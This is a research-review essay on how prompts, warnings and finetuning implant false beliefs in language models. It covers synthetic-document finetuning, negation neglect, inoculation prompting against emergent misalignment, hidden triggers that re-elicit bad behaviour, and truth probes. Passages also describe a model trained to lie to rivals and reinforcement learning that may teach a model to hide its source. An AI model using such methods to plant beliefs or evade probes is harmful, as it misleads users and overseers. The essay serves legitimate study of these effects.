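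Each training example consisted of a tagged fact followed by a document that assumed the fact was true. The model had to predict only the document. The documents varied in type, length and tone, and some stated the fact outright while others only assumed it. The researchers included some true facts so that the model would not learn to treat tagged facts as false. They also included ordinary questions with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact, so that the model would learn to ignore the tag when it was irrelevant.

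This changes what a tagged claim indicates about the text that follows it. In these data, a tagged claim always leads into a document from a world where the claim is true, whether that document is a news report or a textbook passage. In ordinary text, a false claim may instead lead into a debunking or an advertisement for nine more inventions. To predict the tagged data well, a model has to carry the fact over from one kind of author to another. The test with the grid operator's catalogue would check whether it does.

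The researchers then tested the model on facts it had never seen. They counted an answer as a success only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt or the tag, even in its written reasoning. On simple questions, the success rate rose from 9% for the original assistant to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. Each doubling of the number of training facts raised the success rate by a roughly similar amount.

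The rule against mentioning the prompt greatly affects the results. In a smaller experiment with 40 training facts, the original assistant went along with the tagged fact in 30% of its answers, but only 8% of its answers did so without naming the source. Training with 500 documents per fact raised these figures to 57% and 32%. Sutradhar and Roger count an answer that begins "according to the facts provided" as a failure because they want the model to treat the fact as its own knowledge. The planner would be happy with that answer, and might prefer it because it keeps her premise visible, so the relevant figures for her are 30% and 57%.

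Even 30% is far below what Slocum and colleagues' prompted model achieved. Their model was much larger, and they gave it the best of 20 persuasive prompts instead of a single sentence in a tag. Sutradhar and Roger also report that models act on false facts more often when the facts are written in a narrative style.

Their trained model came close to SDF on questions about consequences and on numerical estimates, except for facts dated after the cutoff. It mentioned the prompt more often than SDF models did in practical tasks. It was also weaker when a user asked whether it was sure and then said that authoritative references contradicted its answer. Facts dated after the cutoff and egregious facts remained the hardest. A newly discovered ceramic that conducts perfectly at room temperature could count as either, so the planner's case may be one of the hard ones.

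The training also had advantages. With a low enough learning rate, the model accepted a false fact only when it was in the tag, so a user could switch a premise on and off. The model also remained better than ordinary SDF models at telling real things from invented ones. However, in one published example it supported the tagged fact with made-up authorities and dismissed the true account as outdated. A planner who got such an answer about the ceramic would have to ignore its references, because the laboratories they cite might not exist.

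The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for chosen behaviour, to discourage mentions of the tag. This raised the success rate, but the reward was nearly the same as the measure of success. As the researchers point out, the model might have learned to stop mentioning its source without accepting the fact any more than before.

They therefore also used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's activations into the words they make more likely, to count how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared. In the original assistant, these words were common when the tag held a false fact. In the trained model, both before and after the reinforcement learning, they were about as rare with a false fact in the tag as with a true one. This is evidence that the trained model does not internally mark the premise as false while repeating it. But a model that had learned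 to suppose whatever is in the tag might produce the same result.

### Calling a claim true

The planner could also write above her list that it is true. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) studied how such a phrase affects a model's predictions. They tested 12 pairs of models with up to 14 billion parameters, each pair consisting of a base model and the assistant made from it, on 48,680 short true and false statements in eight languages.

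For each statement y, they compared its probability after a prefix describing factual statements with its probability after a prefix describing non-factual ones:

E(y) = log P(y | factual prefix) − log P(y | non-factual prefix)

A statement can be improbable just because it contains rare words. That lowers both terms, so the subtraction removes much of the effect. To turn the result into a probability, they added the prior log-odds that a statement is true and applied Bayes' rule:

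P(true | y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−E(y) − log [P(true) / P(false)]))

They scored the method by the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher value of E than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score over languages and models was 0.69. The score was 0.78 for English but only about 0.6 for Hindi and Thai. The factual prefix alone gave 0.63 and the non-factual prefix alone gave 0.60, so comparing the two worked better than using either by itself. Base models scored 0.74, compared with 0.65 for assistants that received the text in their usual chat format.

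A base model's predictions therefore depend on whether a prefix labels the next statement as true, and on average they move in the right direction. But this doesn't mean that the prefix makes the model assume the statement. If the model has learned that the ceramic claim is probably false, it should assign the claim a lower probability after "the following is true" than after "the following is false". When the claim appears after "the following is true" anyway, one explanation is that the same unknown author wrote both the heading and the claim, and was wrong. Srey and colleagues measured only how likely each statement was, not what the models would write after it, so their results don't show whether a continuation would assume a claim labelled as true.

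The resulting probabilities also need care because they depend on length normalization and the prior. Srey and colleagues normally divided the log-probabilities by the length of the statement, which hardly changed the ranking but pulled the probabilities towards 50%. Suppose a ten-token claim has an average log-probability of −2.0 per token after the factual prefix and −2.3 after the other. With the division, E is 0.3 and the claim gets a probability of 57%. Without it, E is 3 and the probability is 95%. Both figures assume that true and false statements are equally common, and they fall to 1.3% and 17% with the 1% prior used earlier for the ceramic. When Srey and colleagues varied the share of false statements without correcting the prior, the average gap between estimated probabilities and actual frequencies rose from about 0.1 to 0.4. With the right prior, it fell to as little as 0.04.

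### Naming a source

A more natural way to support a claim is to mention where it came from. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven assistants, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on false statements about academic subjects in five languages. Some prompts asked whether a statement was true. In others, the user was presented as already accepting the statement, either as a student who wanted search terms for an exam or as a professor who wanted papers on the topic. The student's source might be a textbook, a teacher, a friend or the internet, and the professor's might be a colleague or their own research.

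The assistants objected less often to a statement from a textbook than to the same statement from a friend. Probability theory recommends a difference in this direction, since textbooks are more often right. The difference could also come from tact, because correcting someone's textbook is a bigger step than correcting their friend. The results suggest at least some tact, because most of the assistants objected less when a user asked for reading material than when a user asked whether the statement was true, although asking for reading material is hardly evidence for the statement. They could often recognise the error and still not correct it.

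Objections appeared in 65% of the answers to students and professors, but they were easy to miss. Answers averaged about 47 lines, with the objection in two or three of them, and 29% of all answers mixed objections with praise or agreement. If the planner asked for background reading on her ceramic, she might get a long, helpful list with a mild doubt in the middle. She couldn't tell from the list whether the assistant was assuming the ceramic works or just being polite.

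The researchers made objections more common by starting the assistant's reply with "Wait a minute". In English, some models then objected as often as they did when asked directly whether the statement was true, though they also objected to more true statements. The opening words suggest a speaker who has just noticed a problem, and the model continues as that speaker would, even though the words contain no information about the statement.

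To test whether the source changes an assistant's judgement of a statement or only how politely it replies, one could name the textbook or the friend in the direct question as well. If the assistant is more willing to call a statement true when it comes from a textbook, the source has affected its judgement. Only the politeness has changed if the verdict stays the same and just the answers to students differ. Using a base model would avoid the training that makes assistants agreeable, but the model might still predict an agreeable reply because people are often polite to each other in writing.

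## Experiments that put claims in the training documents

In the prompt experiments, the planner's main risk was that a model would drop her premise. Training on documents can cause the opposite error, where the model accepts a claim even though every document that makes it also warns that it is false. A careful reader of those documents would conclude only that somebody had made the claim up.

### A gold medal for Ed Sheeran

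The summary of *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) describes this error for six invented claims, including that Ed Sheeran won the 100-metre gold medal at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level Python textbook. The researchers used a version of SDF to generate varied documents that treated each claim as true. They added several sentences before and after each document, warning that the story was false and that nobody should believe it. In a stricter version, they also put reminders directly before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim.

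Their main model was Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large model from Alibaba. They finetuned a separate copy for each claim and asked each copy 50 questions in four formats, some of which tested whether the model would stand by the claim. The belief rate is the share of answers that treated the claim as true.

| What the model received | Belief rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5% |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
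| Training on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| The documents with warnings, in the prompt | 15.3% |
| Training on documents with warnings and the true story | 39.9% |
| Training on documents that deny the claim in their own sentences | 0% and 7% (two claims) |

The warnings lowered belief by less than four percentage points, and the reminders around each sentence made little further difference. The model could understand the warnings, since it mostly rejected the claims when it read the same documents in its prompt. Mayne and colleagues found the effect in every model they tested, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5.

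With a smaller Qwen model, the researchers also tried four alternatives to a plain warning, such as labelling the story as fiction or giving it a 3% probability of being true. Belief rose from 12% before training to above 97% in every version. If the model had adopted the 3% estimate, belief would have fallen.

Slocum and colleagues had seen a milder form of this with their Llama model. They put a notice at the top of each synthetic document saying that someone had inserted it into the training data to make models believe something false. A second version also summarised the false story and identified the wrong parts. Both notices reduced belief in egregious facts but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones. When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the model easily spotted the notice. Training it beforehand on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about SDF made no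 difference.

The two experiments had different results for egregious claims, even though the claim about Ed Sheeran sprinting is about as implausible as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Mayne and colleagues changed how they generated documents, which they think made the claims easier to implant, and they used newer models. Either change could explain the difference.

### Wordings that worked

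Adding the true story, such as that Noah Lyles won the race, cut belief to 39.9%. Belief stayed highest for the more plausible claims. The only wording that mostly prevented belief denied the claim within the sentence that mentioned it, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". For this test, the researchers wrote new documents that treated the claim as a myth throughout.

The 7% in the table is for the claim that Brennan Holloway, an invented person, works as a dentist. After training on many statements that he was not a dentist, the model denied that he was one when answering open questions, but still wrote "dentist" when it had to fill in a blank. The researchers suspected that the model had simply learned to associate the name with dentistry. They repeated the training without having the model predict any words about dentistry, and belief fell to 1.6%.

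The two kinds of denial plausibly have different effects because the model has to predict different words. A document with a warning at the top still contains the words "Ed Sheeran won", and training makes those words more probable. In a document that denies the claim directly, the words after "Ed Sheeran" are "did not win", so training makes the denial more probable, and the model doesn't have to connect a warning to a separate sentence.

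### What a careful reader would have concluded

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how far the model was from a careful reader. If we treat the belief rates as probabilities, although they are averages over answers and claims, the odds in favour of a claim rose from about 1 to 39 before training to about 7.8 to 1 afterwards, a factor of about 300. A careful reader would raise the odds this much for documents that were about 300 times more likely to exist if the claim was true than if it was false. Without the warnings, the factor was about 470.

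The likelihood ratio for these documents should be below 1, because people rarely attach a notice of fabrication to a true news story. If such documents were ten times as likely to appear when the claim was false, the reader's probability should have fallen from 2.5% to about 0.3%. Further documents with the same notice would add little evidence, because a single project could have produced all of them.

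Even in the prompt, the documents with warnings raised belief by a factor of about 7. That need not always be a mistake, since, as a commenter on the summary pointed out, an oddly specific denial about a prime minister's private life can reasonably make people suspicious. But the commenter also argued that this gives a reader no reason to treat "the following is false: X is Y" differently from "X is not Y", yet the finetuned models treated the two very differently.

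People sometimes make a similar error. Repeating a statement can make it seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. One of the researchers replied to the commenters that, as far as he knew, warnings like theirs cancel this effect in humans, though he was less sure about the long term.

### Two models that predict the documents equally well

Let w be the warning and d the story that follows it. Training on the whole document reduces

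−log P(w) − log P(d | w)

Both terms concern the text of the document. The model could reduce them by learning that Ed Sheeran won, or by learning that stories under such warnings name him as the winner while still treating Noah Lyles as the actual winner. The formula favours neither, because it has no term for how the model answers a question about the race from someone who has never seen the documents.

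Mayne and colleagues tested whether the first solution was available, using the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. They trained a model on documents with repeated warnings together with 150 open questions about the eruption. The original model had written the answers to these questions, so they either denied the eruption or did not mention it. The finetuned model learned to deny the eruption in conversation. Its loss on new documents of the same kind fell from 2.00 to 1.12, matching that of a model trained without the questions.

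The researchers then removed the questions and continued training on the documents. The belief rate soon rose, even though the model was already predicting the documents well. They conclude that training has an inductive bias towards representing the claim as true, meaning that it tends to produce this solution over others that fit the data equally well. They don't know where the bias comes from. Christiano objected to hidden biases of this kind when he proposed searching for z.

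### Finetuning as a way of conditioning

It is tempting to think of finetuning as conditioning with a very long prompt. An ideal predictor that updated on a set of documents D would answer a question x with

P(y | x, D) = Σ P(y | x, h) · P(h | D)

where the sum runs over hypotheses h about both the world and the people who write about it. If all the documents in D carry warnings, the likeliest hypothesis is that someone invented the story and labelled it honestly. The predictor would become better at writing such documents and would give the same answer about the race as before.

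Finetuning instead makes many small changes to the model's weights, each of which makes the next piece of text more probable, and the result need not match the sum above. In these experiments, the finetuned model behaved much more as if it had conditioned on the claim than on the text. The documents contained instructions to do the reverse, so this was not a choice to suppose the claim true.

The error could help the planner. She could generate thousands of documents about the ceramic, honestly label each one as a thought experiment, and probably still get a model that treated the ceramic as real. But it could be a problem for a developer who wanted a model to recognise common rumours. Training on rumours, each under a heading that marked it as false, might teach the model to repeat them.

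The same risk applies to behaviour. Mayne and colleagues wrote conversations in which an assistant behaved badly, and warned above each one that a model should not respond like this. One small Qwen model trained on these documents behaved badly about as often as when it was trained without the warnings. Not all the other models showed this effect.

It is less clear whether the error occurs in pre-training. Commenters asked why models know that Harry Potter is fictional if they ignore such labels. One answer is that many other documents describe him as a character in a book. One of the researchers recalled a test, not included in the paper, in which belief in the more egregious claims ended near 0% when half of the documents supported the claim and half denied it directly. Real text about a famous falsehood usually contains many direct denials.

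Retracted scientific papers might be a natural example of the error, since publishers often leave the text intact and add a notice at the top. In rough early checks by the same team, models repeated the findings of retracted papers when asked about the subject, but mentioned the retraction when asked about the paper itself. These checks are weak evidence, because the training data may have included copies without the notice.

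Another commenter suggested trying lower learning rates and more varied data, which may bring training closer to Bayesian updating, and the researchers agreed that this was worth doing. They suspect that models have seen too few documents with such warnings to learn what to do with them. A small attempt to teach this gave mixed or negative results. In the tag experiments by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, the model learned to discount a source only after many examples of that source being wrong.

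Models can also reject a claim that comes with no warning. One researcher trained Kimi K2.5 on documents claiming that a magnitude 9 earthquake destroyed San Francisco in 2023. In its written reasoning, the model often recalled the earthquake and then dismissed it as the plot of a film. The researcher later thought the learning rate had probably been too low. The model may have been able to dismiss the earthquake only because it resembled familiar fiction, and there is no familiar fiction about Ed Sheeran as a sprinter.

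A model that states a claim as fact may not act on it much. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) finetuned eight models on false documents and compared them with models finetuned on matching true ones. When asked directly, the models trained on false documents gave the false answer 95.8% to 100% of the time. In a game where a fixed rule turned their factual answers into a choice of card, they picked the card for the false answer only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the comparison models. Their accuracy in the game also fell by more than this difference could explain.

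So the planner shouldn't take "the ceramic works" as proof that a finetuned model will use that claim when planning. Slocum and colleagues found that models used implanted facts much more widely, but their tests were easier to pass.

### Prefixes that account for part of a text

Some training methods do use a prefix to limit what a model learns. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Conditional Language Learning with Context*, start from documents that all share a property c, such as being about medicine. If the property is obvious from each document x, then

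log p(x) = log p(c) + log p(x | c)

Ordinary finetuning increases both terms. The first is often easier to increase, so the model becomes inclined to talk about medicine everywhere. To avoid this, they put a sentence describing c before each document, such as "Following is an excerpt from a medical textbook", and left that sentence out of the loss, so that only the second term remained. They write that the prefix can "explain away" features of the text, meaning that the model already expects those features and doesn't have to change to predict them.

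They finetuned Llama 2 models on 18 medical textbooks. To measure how likely a model was to write about a topic, they had it complete the sentence "The text is about". Ordinary finetuning made medicine much more likely and other topics less so, while finetuning with the prefix hardly changed the probabilities. For the model with 7 billion parameters, the average KL divergence from the original model's predictions on general web text was 0.082 without the prefix and 0.036 with it (zero means identical predictions). The finetuned models answered questions about their training text equally well with and without the prefix.

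So the prefix stopped the model from learning the topic but not the facts, which may help explain why warnings fail. A heading about medicine makes medical words likely but doesn't indicate which nerve supplies which muscle, so the model still has to learn that. Similarly, a warning that a story is false doesn't make the story likely to name Ed Sheeran as the winner. Suppose the model gives his name a probability of 0.1% after the warning. Its loss on the name is then −ln 0.001, or about 6.9, and training will change the model to reduce it. If an earlier paragraph has already named him as the winner and raised the probability to 90%, the loss is only about 0.1.

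Mayne and colleagues mention a short experiment that fits this account. They put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message, left it out of the loss, and trained the model to reply with a full document as before. The model did not come to believe the claim at all. Sutradhar and Roger's tagged facts work similarly.

Slocum and colleagues got the same result with a system prompt that described the false world, called it false and told the model to pretend it was true. After training on conversations with this prompt, the model did not believe the false facts when the prompt was removed. Putting the instruction at the top of ordinary documents instead reduced belief but did not prevent it for every kind of fact. They suggest that the training changes the character the model plays when pretending and leaves its truthful character unchanged. The paragraph in the user's message may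 have worked without any instruction to pretend, in which case stating the claim beforehand would be enough.

It is hard to explain on this account why the longer notices by Slocum and colleagues, which also summarised the false story, still failed for plausible facts. This may be because a model trained on the whole document must also learn to predict the notice, including its summary of the story. One could test this by training one model with the notice included in the loss and another with the same notice excluded from it.

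### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting applies the same idea to behaviour. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, with every answer written in Spanish and in capital letters. They wanted the model to learn only the capitals, so they added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." during training. When tested without that prompt, the model almost always answered in English and still often used capitals. Training with a prompt about capitals instead had the opposite effect.

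They also used the method against emergent misalignment, in which a model finetuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in general. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced the general bad behaviour. For insecure code, a prompt saying that the model's code often contains a subtle error also worked, but a similar prompt that didn't mention the error did not. The models still wrote insecure code without the prompt. As with the warnings about Ed Sheeran, the prompt changed what the model inferred about the assistant, but the model still learned the content of the documents.

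Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, sketch a mathematical model of why this works. In a simplified version, let T₀ be how often a model shows a trait without the added prompt, and Tₛ how often it does so with the prompt. Training raises Tₛ to 100%, and a fraction k of that increase carries over to use without the prompt:

T₀ after training = T₀ before training + k · (100% − Tₛ before training)

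If a prompt already makes the model show a trait, training with that prompt can increase the trait only a little. The table shows an invented example in which half of any increase from training with a fixed prompt carries over to use with a different prompt (k = 0.5), and all of it carries over to use with the same prompt. The model normally speaks no Spanish and uses no capitals, and the Spanish prompt makes it speak Spanish 95% of the time.

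| Prompt added in training | Spanish afterwards | Capitals afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| "You always speak in Spanish" | 2.5% | 50% |
| An irrelevant sentence | 50% | 50% |

The irrelevant sentence halves both traits because the model has learned to associate them with a sentence that is now missing. An experimenter who compared only the first two rows would attribute the whole fall in Spanish to the meaning of the Spanish prompt, when about half of it came from this association.

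Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, looked for this effect in seven published experiments. Irrelevant prompts, such as a statement that Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise, suppressed some traits strongly in one experiment and moderately in several others. In the experiment with Spanish and capitals, though, they made the traits carry over better, and nobody knows why. Zhang and colleagues had found a similar effect with topics, where a random string of letters and digits worked about as well as a sentence about medical textbooks because the model learned to expect medicine after that string.

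Riché and Warncke also replaced the fixed inoculation prompt with thousands of paraphrases, so that the model could not rely on one exact wording. This usually brought back the wanted trait, but in most experiments it also brought back some of the unwanted one. They used one training run per condition and cannot say how much of the published results comes from association. They still think the prompt's meaning accounts for most of the effect where the method works well.

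### Traits that return with a similar prompt

A model that has linked a trait to a prefix still has the trait when the prefix is missing. Dubiński and colleagues argue in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that finetuning changes both a model's general tendencies and its tendencies in particular contexts, such as a request that looks like a code template. Inoculation prompting reduces the general change but may leave the context-specific one, which a standard test can miss.

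A trait can also return with prompts that differ from the training prompt. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, found this with prompts that shared keywords with the training prompt, copied its structure or even negated it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a specially trained "quarantine" token in place of an ordinary phrase. Negating the prompt or replacing the token with English synonyms often still produced the bad behaviour, though results varied widely between training runs. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts brought back more of the behaviour when they produced activations closer to those from the training prompt.

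Riché and colleagues propose replacing the inoculation prompt with a small set of extra weights. They first train these weights to produce the unwanted trait, keep them attached and unchanged while the model learns from the mixed data, and then remove them. The simplest version left the model with fewer and weaker hidden triggers than inoculation prompting did, but the model retained less of the wanted trait. The method may suit base models better than prompting does, because base models follow instructions unreliably and prompts inoculate them only weakly.

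The planner might want to link the claim to a prefix so that she could turn her premise on and off. She could finetune a model on documents about the ceramic under the heading "Scenario 7", state the premise in the heading and leave the heading out of the loss. But if she later asked for an ordinary forecast and mentioned a different scenario, the forecast might still include the ceramic. Writing "this is not Scenario 7" might make that more likely. She would have to ask the same question under headings ranging from very similar to unrelated, and see how often the ceramic appeared under each.

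## Measuring inside the model whether a claim is represented as true

A finetuned model may answer that the ceramic works because it treats the ceramic as real, or only because it has learned what documents about the ceramic contain. The planner can't always distinguish these cases by questioning the model, since the answers can be the same in both. Researchers therefore also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes a text, to find out whether they represent a claim as true.

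### Building a truth probe

The usual instrument is a truth probe, the kind of classifier that Slocum and colleagues applied to implanted facts. To build one, a researcher collects several hundred short statements labelled true or false, such as "Ajmer is in India". She runs the model on each statement and records the activations at one layer, usually for the last token. (Layers are the successive stages in which a model processes text.) These activations form a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. If μ₁ is the average vector for the true statements and μ₀ the average for the false ones, their difference gives a direction:

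w = μ₁ − μ₀

A new statement x with activations h(x) then gets the score

s(x) = w · h(x)

which multiplies each number in w by the matching number in h(x) and adds up the results.

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. Then w is (2, 0), and the two averages score 6 and 2, so the researcher might put the boundary at 4. A statement with activations (2.8, 5) scores 5.6 and counts as true. Its second number doesn't affect the score because the two averages have the same second number.

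Marks and Tegmark proposed this method for finding truth directions in 2023, and also used the directions to change models' judgements. Many studies instead use logistic regression, which finds the direction that best predicts the labels. They usually report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. A value near 0 means the probe scores nearly every false statement above nearly every true one.

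### A claim and its author's belief in it

In an earlier example, a continuation that took the ceramic for granted had a probability of 95%, whether the claim had a probability of 50% or 1.2%. Although the output has to fit one author, the activations can contain more than one answer. In the experiment with invented operators by Joshi and colleagues, a small model computed both the true and the false result before it wrote either. A base model might represent both that the list's author believes in the ceramic and that the ceramic probably doesn't exist. A truth probe would then give the claim a low score even while the model kept writing praise for the ceramic. The probe would give the claim a high score if the model had assumed it was true.

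This works only if the probe responds to truth and not to what the author believes. Ordinary training statements don't guarantee that, because their authors would assert the true ones and deny the false ones. To see the problem, let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let u be +1 if the author of the text would assert the statement and −1 if they would deny it. Suppose the score is a sum of the two:

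s = a·t + b·u

In the training statements u equals t, so the score is (a + b)·t, and the labels don't determine how the sum divides into a and b. If the author gets everything backwards, u equals −t and the score becomes (a − b)·t. The probe then ranks true statements above false ones if a is larger than b, ranks them below if b is larger, and does no better than guessing if the two are equal. Real activations may not combine by simple addition, but all three outcomes occur in the experiments below.

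### When the model answers for someone else

Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, finetuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, to answer as either of two characters, Alice or Bob. Each prompt contained an addition equation and one character's name. Alice judges every sum correctly, while Bob thinks the first digit of the answer should be one higher. For "3 + 29 = 42", a finetuned model therefore writes "True" if the prompt names Bob and "False" if it names Alice. Mallen and Belrose trained three versions of each model with different prompt formats, and called all 24 resulting models "quirky".

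They then trained probes on Alice's easy sums and tested them on Bob's hard ones, where both numbers had at least four digits. Difference-of-means probes predicted the correct answers with an average AUROC of 0.81. The models' own answers for Alice scored 0.89 on hard sums, so the probes recovered much of what the models could work out. A probe that tracked Bob's answers would have scored below 0.5. The activations therefore contained evidence of the right answer while the model was writing Bob's wrong one.

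In the middle layers, probes trained on Alice still tracked the right answer when the prompt named Bob. In later layers, most kinds of probe often switched to Bob's answers, perhaps because those layers contribute more directly to the next word. In many middle layers, probes trained on Bob also tracked Bob's rule when the prompt named Alice, so the models seem to have computed both characters' answers regardless of the name.

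A base model has to predict text by far more than two authors, and Mallen and Belrose think it implausible that a model represents every author's knowledge in most contexts. Their score also fell from about 0.85 to 0.74 with a mixture of 13 prompt formats. The experiment shows that a model that has learned to produce both the truth and a character's answer can represent them separately, but not how often this happens in ordinary text.

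*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports the reverse outcome in a game. The prompt gives the model a secret value of 0 or 1, which it should tell to an ally, while giving a rival the opposite value. Jayabahu rewarded a Gemma model for playing this way until it lied to rivals in every test. At the final layer, a probe trained only on conversations with allies then had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. It ranked almost every pair of cases in the wrong order, which might suggest that the model had stopped representing the truth.

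A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the secret. In conversations with allies, the true value and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations may track either one. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. As in the quirky models, the result depended on the layer, and at earlier layers the probe trained only on allies also found the true value.

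Training on both kinds of conversation also doubled the number of examples and supplied correct labels for the rival cases, so the improvement may not come only from separating truth from the expected answer. The prompt also contained the secret, so the probe may have found a stored copy of it. The planner's prompt does not include whether the ceramic works, so a probe would have to find a judgement that the model had inferred.

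Retraining the probe for each prompt can create apparent differences between prompts. Jayabahu gave a Llama model 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. Scores ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 when the probe was retrained for each wording, but only from 0.875 to 1.000 with one fixed probe. If the planner wants to compare prompts, she should use the same probe for all of them.

### Playing Aristotle

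In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) asked whether an assistant that plays Aristotle also starts to represent Aristotle's beliefs as true. They used 15 characters: ten historical people and five character types from historical periods. For each one, they wrote 120 falsehoods that the character would have believed and 120 on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that light travels through the "luminiferous aether". Both groups of claims are false, so any difference in how the model represents them would come from the character.

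They induced the characters in several ways. Some models received only a description in the system prompt, or a series of questions and answers about the character's life. Others were trained on 300 sample conversations per character. The most thorough method, called Open Character Training, starts from a short description of the character's voice and worldview. The model is trained to prefer answers in character to its usual ones, then trained on reflections it wrote as the character.

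For comparison, they also trained some models on bad medical advice, which produced emergent misalignment. On their scale, 0 is the average score of ordinary false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones. The table gives results for the larger model, Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training | Rise in probe score | Defends the claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample conversations | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
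| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows use different claims. The rows for the characters use falsehoods that the characters would have believed. In the row for emergent misalignment, the rise is for claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, while the other two columns cover 13 kinds of claim. The order of the rises may therefore depend partly on the choice of claims. The first two rows are easier to compare because both concern the same characters.

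Prompts also changed the probe scores little, although every prompted model identified itself as its character. This is consistent with a model that predicts an author's words and keeps the author's beliefs separate from its own estimate of the truth. But in experiments by Slocum and colleagues, probes usually rated a false fact as true after a system prompt had described a world where it was true. Both studies used the same Llama assistant. The results plausibly differ because the role-play prompts described a person, while the others described the world and stated the fact. If so, asking the model to be an engineer who believes in the ceramic would change its internal representation of the claim less than describing a world where the ceramic exists.

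The scores are hard to read as degrees of belief, though. After training on sample conversations, the characters' false beliefs scored 0.43, which implies that they had scored about 0.38 before any training, already well above ordinary falsehoods. The beliefs' past popularity can't fully explain this, because falsehoods that the characters would have rejected had similar scores. The probe may respond partly to how plausible a sentence sounds. Its scores were still somewhat related to behaviour. A model defended about 7% of statements that scored one standard deviation below the average and 27% of those one standard deviation above it.

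Finetuning also makes it unclear whether to retrain the probe. Finetuning can rotate the truth direction, so a probe trained on the original model may no longer fit, but a new probe may measure something different. Sturgeon and colleagues used new probes for the finetuned models. They report that the old probes gave equal or larger rises for emergent misalignment, so that result is more secure. For Open Character Training, the old probes also showed the rise for false beliefs, but not a matching fall for modern truths that the characters' contemporaries would have rejected.

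### A direction that follows the conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues found a much larger effect of role-play. They gave Gemma 3 assistants yes-or-no questions, added each possible answer in turn, and measured the activations at the answer. They measured how well the model separated factual from non-factual answers by the difference between their scores.

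They first told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two reversed answers. The probe's scores then reversed, so that it scored false answers as factual. They then added opposite-day examples to the training data, to find a direction that stayed the same when the expected answers changed. The same remedy worked in the game with allies and rivals.

Even this improved direction reversed in longer conversations. In one, an assistant described the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. Afterwards, the probe scored false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones. The largest model's own answers to those questions fell from 78% correct to 0%, while its answers about general science stayed at least 95% correct. A conversation written by another model had a similar effect, so the reversal did not depend on the model having made the claims itself.

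In another conversation, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the scores changed back and forth as the model spoke for each side. Lampinen and colleagues take this as evidence of role-play rather than changing beliefs. In the earlier sum, the author's answer seems to have outweighed the truth on the topics under discussion. A high score for the ceramic within an enthusiast's text could therefore show only that the model was predicting what an enthusiast would write.

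Science-fiction stories had a much weaker effect. After a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the model's scores for questions about that civilisation barely changed. Another model had written the story, and the researchers presented it as the assistant's reply to a user who had asked for one. The request made it clear that the story was fiction, and a careful reader would also have treated it that way. In contrast, models finetuned on documents with warnings ignored the warnings.

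It isn't clear why the chakra conversation changed the probe's results so much more than the role-play prompts did. Sturgeon and colleagues put each statement in the user's message, whereas Lampinen and colleagues measured the assistant's own answers. This difference may not explain the gap, because the role-play results hardly changed when the statements came from the assistant instead. Another possible reason is that the conversations contained the disputed claims, as the prompts by Slocum and colleagues did. An experiment could use the same model and probe while separately varying who makes the statement and whether the context contains the disputed claims.

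Context can also change truth directions when the model isn't playing a role. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared truth directions with and without added context and found that, in most cases, relevant context changed them more than random context did. Added context also generally made true and false statements easier to separate. New information should affect a judgement, so a shifted score does not by itself show that the model has switched authors.

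### After training on a false fact

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* trained Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on synthetic documents that assumed a false fact. It then used probes to test whether the models represented the fact, some likely consequences and the negations of those consequences as true. For example, if astronomers had discovered a dwarf planet in 2024, schools would be somewhat more likely to have updated their science lessons in 2025. For the planner, the matching question is whether a model that represents the claim about the ceramic as true also represents it as true that someone can make wire from the ceramic. The table gives the probabilities from the larger model's probe.

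| Implanted fact | Before | After | Change for consequences | Change for their negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes need frozen butter and other bad advice | 0.09 | 0.47 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Astronomers found a new dwarf planet in 2024 | 0.85 | 0.94 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Mathematical results depend on location | 0.40 | 0.94 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

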